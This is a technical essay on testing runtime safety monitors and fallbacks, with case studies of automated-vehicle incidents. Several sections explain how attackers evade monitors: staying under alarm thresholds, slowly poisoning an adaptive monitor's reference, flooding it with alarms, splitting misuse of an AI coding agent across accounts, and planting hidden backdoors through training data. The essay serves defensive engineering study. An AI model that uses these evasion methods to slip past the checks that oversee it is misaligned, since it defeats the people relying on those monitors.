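Counting encounters instead of trips makes the task manageable. The old software failed in 5% of encounters with badly towed vehicles, so 60 encounters without a failure are enough to show an improvement, and 600 would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.5%. Engineers can stage these encounters on a test track or in simulation within days. The result depends on how well the tests represent real encounters, and repeating the same scene 600 times provides little more evidence than running it once.

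The same distinction explains why CrowdStrike's earlier releases were misleading. The company had released rules of the same type four times since March, on a very large number of computers, without trouble. But none of those rules used field 21, so there had been no relevant exposures.

### Rules on changes after approval

Regulators used to approve a fixed product, which works poorly for software that changes every few weeks. Requiring a new approval for every change delays repairs, but without any new approvals the product in use may soon have little in common with the one the regulator examined.

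The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise updates to medical devices in advance through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it carries out the agreed tests. A plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if accuracy stays above a stated level for every patient group, but it would not cover using the device to diagnose another disease. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

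The EU AI Act applies a similar principle to high-risk systems. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

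These requirements have limited application to driving and finance. The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle-approval law, and its high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates. A manufacturer needs a certified management system that records which software each vehicle has and checks whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The United States doesn't apply the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and repair safety defects through recalls, as Waymo has done repeatedly.

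Regulation 156 also requires that after a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects against a lost connection or a flat battery halfway through installation. The requirement alone doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse, so the manufacturer has to detect the problem through its own monitoring and reverse the update.

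## Testing the whole system, including against an attacker

A company that relies on its own monitoring to catch a bad update needs evidence that the monitoring works. Most published tests measure only how well the detector separates normal examples from abnormal ones. They don't measure whether the alarm comes in time, whether the fallback then works, or how well the defence withstands an attacker who has studied it.

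### What detector accuracy leaves out

Suppose engineers stage 1,000 hazards in a simulator, each of which would cause a collision if nothing intervened. The monitor flags 950 of them, a detection rate of 95%. The response takes effect before the deadline in 800 of those cases, and the fallback avoids the collision in 760 of the 800. The defence therefore prevents 76% of the collisions. A perfect detector with the same delays and fallback would prevent about 40 more, while meeting the deadline after every alarm would prevent about 140 more. A team that worked only on detector accuracy would therefore miss the larger improvement.

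Small errors can also combine. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal model loses the obstacle's position and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. Testing the model alone would reveal the wrong prediction but not how the planner and the delay make it dangerous.

The runway experiment described earlier used three measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define for whole systems. Let $S$ score the safety of everything that follows a prediction, and $M$ the progress of the system's task:

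$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain}&=\mathbb E[S_{\text{monitored}}-S_{\text{unmonitored}}]\\
\text{residual hazard}&=\mathbb E[S_{\text{perfect model}}-S_{\text{monitored}}]\\
\text{availability cost}&=\mathbb E[M_{\text{unmonitored}}-M_{\text{monitored}}]
\end{aligned}$$

The safety gain can be negative, for instance if a monitor makes a car brake so often that it causes more collisions from behind than it prevents in front. Dario and colleagues simplified the measures for single images by counting every wrong output as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe. On a road, that would count overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement as no less dangerous than overlooking one in the lane. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the general version of the measures for a driving monitor because ordinary accuracy scores treat all errors as equally hazardous. The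 results apply only to the model and operating domain tested, so an operator has to repeat the test after updating the model.

Such tests are still rare. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that researchers mostly evaluate models as separate components, usually on accuracy alone. It found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating models within a working system. It also distinguishes reliability (performing well in expected conditions), robustness (performing well in slightly unusual ones) and resilience (performing or recovering in unpredicted ones). Researchers have concentrated on the reliability of components and largely neglected resilience. There is therefore least evidence about the unpredicted conditions that runtime defences mainly exist to handle. The National Academies also doubt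 that general-purpose scores can establish safety, and call for measures tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios.

### What a test should report

For the 1,000 staged hazards, a useful report might look like this:

| Measure | Made-up result |
|---|---|
| Detection latency | 0.4 s typically, over 1.3 s in the slowest 5% |
| Intervention latency | 0.3 s typically, over 0.5 s in the slowest 5% |
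| Hazards caught before harm | 760 of 1,000 |
| Missed interventions | 50 without an alarm, 150 too late |
| Needless interventions | 6 in 1,000 hours of normal driving |
| Fallback success | 760 of the 800 that started in time |
| Safe response when the monitor fails | 18 of 20 staged failures |

The report should also give the sum of the two latencies for each hazard. An overloaded computer can delay both the alarm and the response, so the slowest alarms and the slowest responses may occur together. The report should separately count hazards that no response could have prevented.

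To test the last row, engineers have to break the monitor on purpose. They can crash it, delay its output, or freeze it so that it keeps repeating its last "normal" result. A frozen monitor may be more dangerous than a crashed one because the rest of the system keeps receiving "normal" results. A time stamp on each message would reveal old results unless the monitor attaches new time stamps to them, so the test should include that failure too.

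### What each kind of test can show

No single method can produce all of these figures.

| Method | Best for | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Latency, because engineers know exactly when the fault began | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Replay of recordings | False alarms in real conditions | How other people would react to the response |
| Simulation | Hazards too dangerous to stage | Errors in the simulator's own assumptions |
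| Live drill | Whether staff, permissions and connections work | Behaviour in rare or truly dangerous conditions |

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure, for example by disconnecting a sensor or adding noise to an image. Engineers can do this in a simulator or on real equipment. They tend to inject faults one at a time, which misses combinations such as a dirty lens during a network failure. In a live drill, staff respond to a staged incident. A drill can reveal that nobody on the night shift has permission to stop the system, but people who expect a drill may respond faster than they would otherwise.

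*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares recordings, physical equipment and simulation as ways to test attack detection. The researchers recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic from a working US water facility, ran attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant, and simulated a power grid. They rate recordings as best for measuring false alarms and worst for measuring the damage an attack could do. They rate simulation the opposite way, and a physical test plant as partly suitable for both. In the test plant, they couldn't switch the pumps on and off rapidly, as one attack required, because this would have broken the pumps.

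A team can take its false-alarm figure from recordings and its prevention figure from simulation, but both must use the same software version and threshold. Otherwise the team could combine the low false-alarm rate of a high threshold with the fast detection of a low one, and report performance that no version of the system achieves.

### The damage an undetected attacker can do

In one stage of the test plant, a pump adds acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. In one attack, Urbina and colleagues sent false pH readings that kept the pump running. In another, they made the pump ignore the command to stop while reporting that it had stopped. A limit on single readings detected only the first attack, whereas CUSUM detected both, along with several random attacks, for a detection rate of 100% on these tests.

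However, none of the attacks tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the monitor's signal just below it, and can adjust the attack if the engineers lower the threshold. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, for good and bad monitors alike. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how much harm such an attacker can do:

$$\text{damage rate}=\max_{\text{attacks that raise no alarm}}\frac{\text{deviation from the safe value}}{\text{time}}.$$

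They plot this against the false-alarm interval. If two monitors have the same interval, the one with the lower damage rate is better.

CUSUM limits how far an attacker can falsify readings without setting off an alarm. Suppose a monitor predicts each water level from the previous reading, and the error is the difference between the prediction and the new reading. If the alarm sounds only when a single error exceeds 5 cm, an attacker can add 5 cm every time, or 300 cm over 60 readings. A CUSUM monitor that ignores the first 0.5 cm of each error and sounds the alarm when the rest adds up to more than 5 cm would allow one jump of 5.5 cm and then 0.5 cm per reading, or 35 cm over the same 60 readings.

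In the plant's water tank, CUSUM prevented an undetected attacker from causing a spill, while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The limit on single readings could prevent the spill only with a threshold so low that it raised many false alarms. The comparison is convincing, but the 170 minutes is a rough figure because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, enough for only about three false alarms.

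For the acid pump, the result depended on the model that predicted the pH. With the best model, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, compared with less than three minutes with two simpler models. None of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely. The extra minutes are useful only if something other than the monitor's alarm reveals the attack in that time, such as an independent pH probe that the attacker cannot reach.

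*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) bases warnings on this kind of estimate. It calculates how soon a hidden attack could cause damage from the present state, and issues more serious warnings as that time gets shorter. An operator could compare this time with the intervention latency and move the plant to a safer state before there is any evidence of an attack.

A complete absence of alarms can be suspicious, because a working monitor raises occasional false alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) therefore also considers attacks that trigger alarms at the normal false-alarm rate. Operators who have learned to dismiss a few alarms a day would probably dismiss these too.

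The controller, as well as the monitor, can limit the damage from an attack. In the simulated grid, Urbina and colleagues tried a controller that corrects accumulated errors. An attacker who manipulated the grid's equipment could then stay undetected only by letting the attack fade away. The same controller gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings. No detection threshold will help if an attacker controls every sensor and actuator, because the readings can match the predictions perfectly while the plant moves into danger.

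### Misuse spread over many accounts

Someone misusing an AI model can also stay below a threshold by splitting a forbidden task among several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against thirty targets in which the attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

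Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while the service is running. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from any account. When enough suspicion has accumulated in a group, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. Comparing each request with a summary of each group, instead of with every past request, keeps the delay negligible for about 99% of traffic.

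They tested it on computer-security exercises, which they split among agents and hid in simulated traffic. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
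| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Brown and colleagues also counted the harmful steps before detection, because a campaign can do harm before its first refusal. On their main measure, the new monitor reduced this count from 37.2 to 25.4 in the heavier traffic. Steps are a better unit than seconds here, since an attacker can pause for a day without losing progress.

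At that setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns but refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor would have to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. In a service with a million harmless conversations a day, 4.30% is 43,000 refusals a day. The advantage of monitoring across accounts also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

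Six people who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that rewording related tasks could split them across groups and delay the review, and that ambiguous requests kept in memory too long caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that attackers had varied and reused across accounts.

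### ConfGuard and the slow attack

A monitor that keeps learning what is normal adapts to drift, but an attacker can exploit this. Dey, Velay and colleagues describe one such attack, "frog-boiling", in *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020). The attacker introduces traces of an attack so gradually that the monitor comes to accept the whole attack as normal.

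Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, measured how successful such an attack can be. Their monitor protects an AI agent that decides when machines need maintenance. A model estimates from sensor readings how many operating cycles an engine has left, capped at 125. An attacker who distorts the readings can send a healthy engine for needless maintenance, which the paper prices at $200, or make a failing engine look healthy, which risks a $50,000 breakdown.

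ConfGuard checks each new estimate of an engine's remaining life against a physical rule. Remaining life never rises, and each cycle of use reduces it by at most one cycle. If the estimate was 80 cycles, it should be about 70 ten cycles later. The monitor adjusts the last 30 accepted estimates in this way and uses their median as a reference, so that one bad estimate doesn't distort it. It escalates the decision to a person if the new estimate is too far above or below this reference, or if its margin of error extends too far below zero.

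A fixed limit of 0 to 125 cycles would be much weaker, because an attacker could raise a failing engine's estimate from 10 to 70 cycles and stay within it. An attacker with a single reading to exploit could hide 15.1% of failing cases under the fixed limit and none under ConfGuard. The same attacker could trigger needless maintenance for 52.9% of healthy engines under the fixed limit and 4.6% under ConfGuard.

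The threshold is hard to calibrate because each window of sensor data shares 29 of its 30 cycles with the next one. If the monitor wrongly rejects an estimate, its history also goes out of date, so it may reject the following ones too. In one version with a history of five estimates, treating the windows as separate examples gave a threshold that escalated 14.0% of clean windows, when the target was 5%. Arunkumar and colleagues instead run the monitor over each engine's whole recorded trajectory. With $m$ clean engines and $L_i$ the share of engine $i$'s windows that the monitor escalates, they widen the threshold until

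$$\frac{L_1+\dots+L_m+1}{m+1}\le 0.05.$$

As a precaution, $L_i$ is the highest share at that threshold or any wider one. The extra 1 covers the case where the monitor escalates every window for the next engine, so the method needs at least 19 engines for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. It guarantees the average across similar engines, not the rate for any particular one.

ConfGuard escalated 2.7% of 10,196 clean windows from 100 simulated jet engines. It escalated 8% of clean decisions in tests with the full agent, because those decisions came from later in the engines' lives, when the estimates are noisier.

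The next table shows what happened when an attack continued from the time each engine began to wear.

| Attack | Engines with an escalation before harm | Healthy windows that led to needless maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distortion of the sensors | 100% | 14.2% |
| Tailored to the system but ignoring the monitor | 100% | 13.8% |
| Slow and always within the accepted range | 0% | 63.8% |

In the top two rows, ConfGuard escalated before the first harmful decision on every engine, but some later harmful decisions still got through, so the protection depends on someone acting on the first escalation. On a harder set of engines, with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, it caught only 53.9% of 154 attacked engines before harm. However, the attack was weak there and altered few decisions.

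The slow attack succeeds by shaping the monitor's history. The monitor accepts each false estimate because it is close enough to the reference, and each accepted estimate moves the reference further from the truth. An attacker can make an engine at the 125-cycle cap appear to need immediate maintenance after as few as four windows. With a history of five estimates, lowering the threshold by raising the target for clean escalations from 5% to 20% reduced the attack's success only from 86.8% to 77.5%. The slow attack also hid 22.1% of failing cases, with or without the monitor. These figures assume an attacker who can choose the best distortion at every step, so a real attacker might succeed less often.

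Comparing ConfGuard with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance shows why a test needs an adaptive attacker. The detector blocked the fixed distortion completely in single-window tests on healthy engines, while ConfGuard let 0.6% of windows lead to needless maintenance. When the attacker tailored the distortion to each threshold, the detector failed on 50.4% of windows and ConfGuard on 4.6%.

The tests of the full agent also showed that ConfGuard's second check can make sensor attacks more successful if it is used without the physical rule. The check compares the urgency of the agent's decision with the urgency the estimate implies. It stopped malicious text in maintenance documents from changing the urgency, which had happened in 29% of cases with only a defensive prompt. But when Arunkumar and colleagues used the check without the rule, the success rate of sensor attacks rose from 54%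 to 88%. The agent had often responded to a false estimate by cautiously asking for an inspection, and the check made it follow the estimate instead. With both the check and the rule, the rate was 12%.

### Too many alarms to answer

An attacker who cannot avoid the alarm may instead set it off constantly. Arunkumar and colleagues found a distortion that made ConfGuard escalate 96.1% of decisions, about 35 times the normal share. The agent made no wrong decisions, but it did almost no useful work. At $45 per escalation, staff time cost about $43 per decision.

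They point out that a flood of alarms at least shows that something is wrong. They suggest, but haven't tested, treating an unusually high alarm rate across all machines as evidence of an attack. They also recommend limiting escalations, but the operator must decide what happens to cases above the limit. If the agent handles them alone, an attacker can cause a flood to get a harmful decision through. A safer rule would return the affected machines to a fixed maintenance schedule until staff have investigated. Similarly, a bank could hold large payments while continuing to process small ones.

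### Protecting the reference and the training data

Each of the main remedies for slow attacks and poisoning has a weakness.

A *frozen reference model* is a copy of normal behaviour that new data cannot change. An attacker cannot shift it gradually, but it becomes outdated as the real system changes. ConfGuard's results show both effects. When Arunkumar and colleagues updated its reference only at inspections 25 cycles apart, the slow attack's success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.0%, with no increase in clean escalations. With inspections 50 cycles apart, the rate was 65.5%, slightly higher than with the original design. An operator can use an adapting monitor daily and regularly compare it with a frozen one. A growing gap between them could reflect ordinary drift or an attack, so a person has to find the cause before approving a new frozen copy.

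A *limit on the rate of change* gives that person time. If the payment size a fraud monitor treats as normal can grow by at most 1% a day, an attacker needs about 70 days to double it. A monthly comparison with the frozen copy would reveal the rise, which could be up to 35% by then. The limit also slows adaptation to legitimate changes. If spending doubles in the week before a holiday, the monitor will raise false alarms until staff override the limit, and attackers may time their activity for that moment.

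*Trusted data* is data that the attacker cannot choose or label. Dey and colleagues have an analyst label alarms. They also keep a store of past harmless events from which they can rebuild the model. The store comes partly from a random sample of events with low anomaly scores, so traces of a slow enough attack could enter it. Dated copies would let the team return to one made before the attack, if it can work out when the attack began.

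The random investigations that help a bank deal with late fraud reports can also give it trusted labels. Suppose one approved payment in 1,000 is normally fraudulent, and investigators check 1,000 random approved payments a day at $5 each. In 30 days they would expect to find 30 frauds. If a poisoned update had doubled the fraud that gets through, they would expect 60, which is far too many to be chance. But the checks would cost $150,000 a month and would probably miss a scam that affected one payment in a million.

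The team also has to test the model trained on the full data mixture, because screening each batch separately can miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found, in experiments on small models, that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor once clean, contrasting examples are added. Even a staged rollout may not expose a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the attacker supplies the trigger. A fallback that doesn't use the model or its training data can still limit the harm, if something independent of the model can activate it.

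## What happened when vehicles detected or responded too late

Staged tests cover only the hazards that engineers thought of. Crashes and near-crashes on public roads reveal others. Automated cars record so much data that investigators can sometimes time the onset of the hazard, its detection, the decision, the response and the outcome to a fraction of a second. In several of the best-documented cases, the sensors picked up the hazard early enough, but a later stage failed.

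### Tempe, 2018: detected early, recognised late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car had been travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the road was dry and lit by street lights, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash.

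The automated system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. These changes in classification mattered because software usually predicts an object's movement from its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane will probably continue along it, while a person on foot may be crossing. The system tracked the woman until the crash but never predicted her path correctly. The car slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

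The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Assuming the braking strength and 0.3-second response time from the earlier braking example, it needed to recognise the danger about 1.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. It therefore had about 3.8 seconds from the first detection to recognise the danger, but it took 4.4.

Even so, a late alarm could have made the crash much less severe. Under the same assumptions, braking hard from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 41 km/h and the impact energy by more than half. Uber had ruled this out in two ways. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* describes "action suppression", the precaution against false alarms mentioned earlier, which held back planned braking for one second while the system alerted the human operator.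 The vehicle had 1.2 seconds left and needed 0.3 seconds to respond, so the delay used up the remaining time. According to the NTSB, the design also didn't allow emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it.

Avoiding the crash then depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Drivers in the takeover studies described earlier needed a little under three seconds on average to take over in an emergency, so a warning 1.2 seconds before impact was of little use to anyone who wasn't already watching the road.

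Other safeguards were missing too. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators not paying attention. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was disabled during automated testing. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

The system therefore failed in two ways that a better camera would not have fixed. It recognized the hazard late, and Uber had designed the response to rely on a person who might not be ready.

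### San Francisco, 2023: the response that caused a second injury

The second crash involved two separate harms, each with its own deadline. On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crossed a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing the far side against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two outside reviews that Cruise commissioned. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

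| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
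| −0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | It sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The technical review found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. According to the formula for a stationary hazard, the brakes had to take effect within 0.1 to 0.3 seconds of that moment, depending on how hard the car could brake. The software took 0.37 seconds to predict the collision and another 0.16 seconds to send the commands, and hard braking began only after contact.

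A few tenths of a second left the car very little time to respond, but it had earlier warnings. The software made its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian four seconds before she entered the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan hit her about two seconds before she entered it. Neither event slowed the car because the software didn't consider collisions between other road users. A risk estimate that included such collisions could have triggered braking while the lane was still clear. Some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through an impact like this. But slowing down would not have required the car to predict where she would land, and the review judged that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

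The second harm began after the car had stopped. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. This car would have stayed where it was if its system had diagnosed the collision correctly. According to Carrier Management (2024), the consultancy Exponent found that the system had failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car hit her, and misjudged the car's position. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

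Once the car had stopped, it had no comparable deadline for moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited ten seconds, they would have had a chance to keep it still. Koopman argues that after the car lost track of someone who had probably just been struck, it should at least have needed remote approval before moving.

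One monitor did limit the harm. About four seconds after impact, a front wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The system detected the wheel slip without recognising its cause and entered a degraded mode, which brought the car to a stop. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 m). But the car took five seconds to stop after the wheel spin, partly because a mode described as triggering an "immediate stop" slowed it gradually.

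The reviews found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would not have raised an alert, even though the software had lost track of a person who was still there. A Waymo collision that led to a recall in November 2026 may have involved a related weakness. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a car that followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view.

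Cruise's staff also responded slowly. The remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that one reason was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### The flooded road: a correct detection and a weak response

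On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. This account is Waymo's, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected the hazard correctly but chose the wrong response.

Slowing down left more time for a better decision, but the software still had to make it before the car reached the water. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, but driving into deep water can make the car impossible to control. If the software cannot tell how deep the water is, it needs a rule for when that uncertainty justifies stopping.

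Waymo restricted its fleet much faster than it could fix the fault. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high flood risk. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, so NHTSA told it to amend the report once it could describe one. The restriction reduced the cars' exposure to floods, but a car that met an unexpected one could still make the same mistake.

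### Austin, January 2026: a wrong answer from a person

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The stop was safe, but remote assistance then led the car to commit a violation.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody crashed. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

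Both the detection and the initial response worked, and the car had time to wait for the bus to retract its arms. The human decision was wrong, and the system allowed that one answer to override the safe state.

If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car only waits a little longer than necessary, but a wrong "No" may send it towards children crossing the road. A system could therefore accept a single "Yes" but require more evidence for a "No". If agents misjudged 1% of active school buses, relying on one agent would let 1 car in 100 drive off too early. Requiring two agents to agree would reduce that to 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. In practice, both might misread the same blurred video, so it would be safer if the car also checked for flashing lights or an extended arm before driving off.

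### San Francisco, December 2025: many cars stopped at once

A month before the Austin incident, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a major power failure in San Francisco because they could not cope with the dark traffic lights, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. The hazard was obvious, and stopping avoided the immediate danger of driving through a junction without signals, but the cars then had no prompt way to resume driving or clear the road.

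One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but many cars stopping together can block a junction that ambulances need. Remote operators cannot quickly respond to every car at once, so each car needs to be able to treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as an all-way stop, or reach a parking place, without waiting for an operator.

### Waymo on the freeway, April to November 2026

When a weakness affects a whole fleet, the useful measure is how many more incidents happen between the first warning and an effective response. Waymo's record with closed freeway lanes is unusually well documented. The table draws on the filing for the company's first freeway recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). For the autumn, it uses *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Rivers and Wilkins, 2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*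 (Paoletto, 2026) and Claims Journal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee begins its review, which leads to temporary restrictions on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
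| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again, until Waymo has found and addressed the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install a software update |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 29 June | All of Waymo's driverless vehicles have the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight new incidents involve closed freeway lanes |
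| 6 November | Waymo changes its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving takes effect |
| By 18 November | Waymo halts freeway service across the United States |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, for 4,488 vehicles, without a final remedy |

The incidents had more than one cause. In April, the cars failed to recognise closure signs. In May, Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a detection failure, but giving too much priority to other hazards is a failure to choose the right response, which a better cone detector would not correct.

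Waymo's June update covered both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. The company also improved its information on planned closures and expanded the help that remote staff could give. It therefore resumed freeway service with a remedy aimed at the known causes. The incidents that began in October are strong evidence that the remedy was incomplete, but they cannot establish whether it reduced the rate of such incidents. That would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed before and after the update. Waymo may also have been driving more freeway miles by the autumn.

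The incidents also came in clusters. Twelve of the 13 cars listed for April and May entered construction zones on two days. If software misreads a closure, it can make the same mistake in every car that follows the same route. A fleet monitor could block that stretch of road for the rest of the fleet as soon as the first car enters it, without waiting for engineers to find the cause. Whether this would have helped depends on how much time passed between cars, which is unknown because the recall filing gives dates but no times.

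The restriction in May came the day after the incidents, but the autumn response took longer. Eight incidents occurred over more than five weeks before the update on 6 November. The update was not enough, as three cars entered closed lanes three days later. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo halted freeway service nationwide only after California had imposed its ban.

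California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where construction workers were present, despite Waymo's corrective actions and restrictions. Before it can resume these operations, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

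Waymo says the closed-lane incidents in the second recall caused no collisions or injuries, and that it is working with the state to resume service. It describes the recalls as a standard part of refining its technology as it expands. The lack of injuries is better evidence about the harm so far than about the risk, because the outcome also depended on where workers and machinery happened to be.

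### Did the school-bus repair work?

The Austin incident in January followed a recall that was meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault started with software released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. An older feature made the cars avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

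Each component had a sensible purpose, and the fault appeared only when the new predictions interacted with the old feature. Testing the prediction model alone could easily miss it. A regression test would need a scene in which a car stops for a bus and then has to stay stopped.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and identified the first known event through field monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then passed it before the stop arm had folded in. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to send out a fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

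The full repair took 56 days from the first known event. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, after the monitoring had detected the first event. That event may not have looked like part of a pattern at the time. However, once the number of events was rising, Waymo could have considered returning to the previous release or avoiding school buses at pick-up times. Waymo mentions neither option in its filing.

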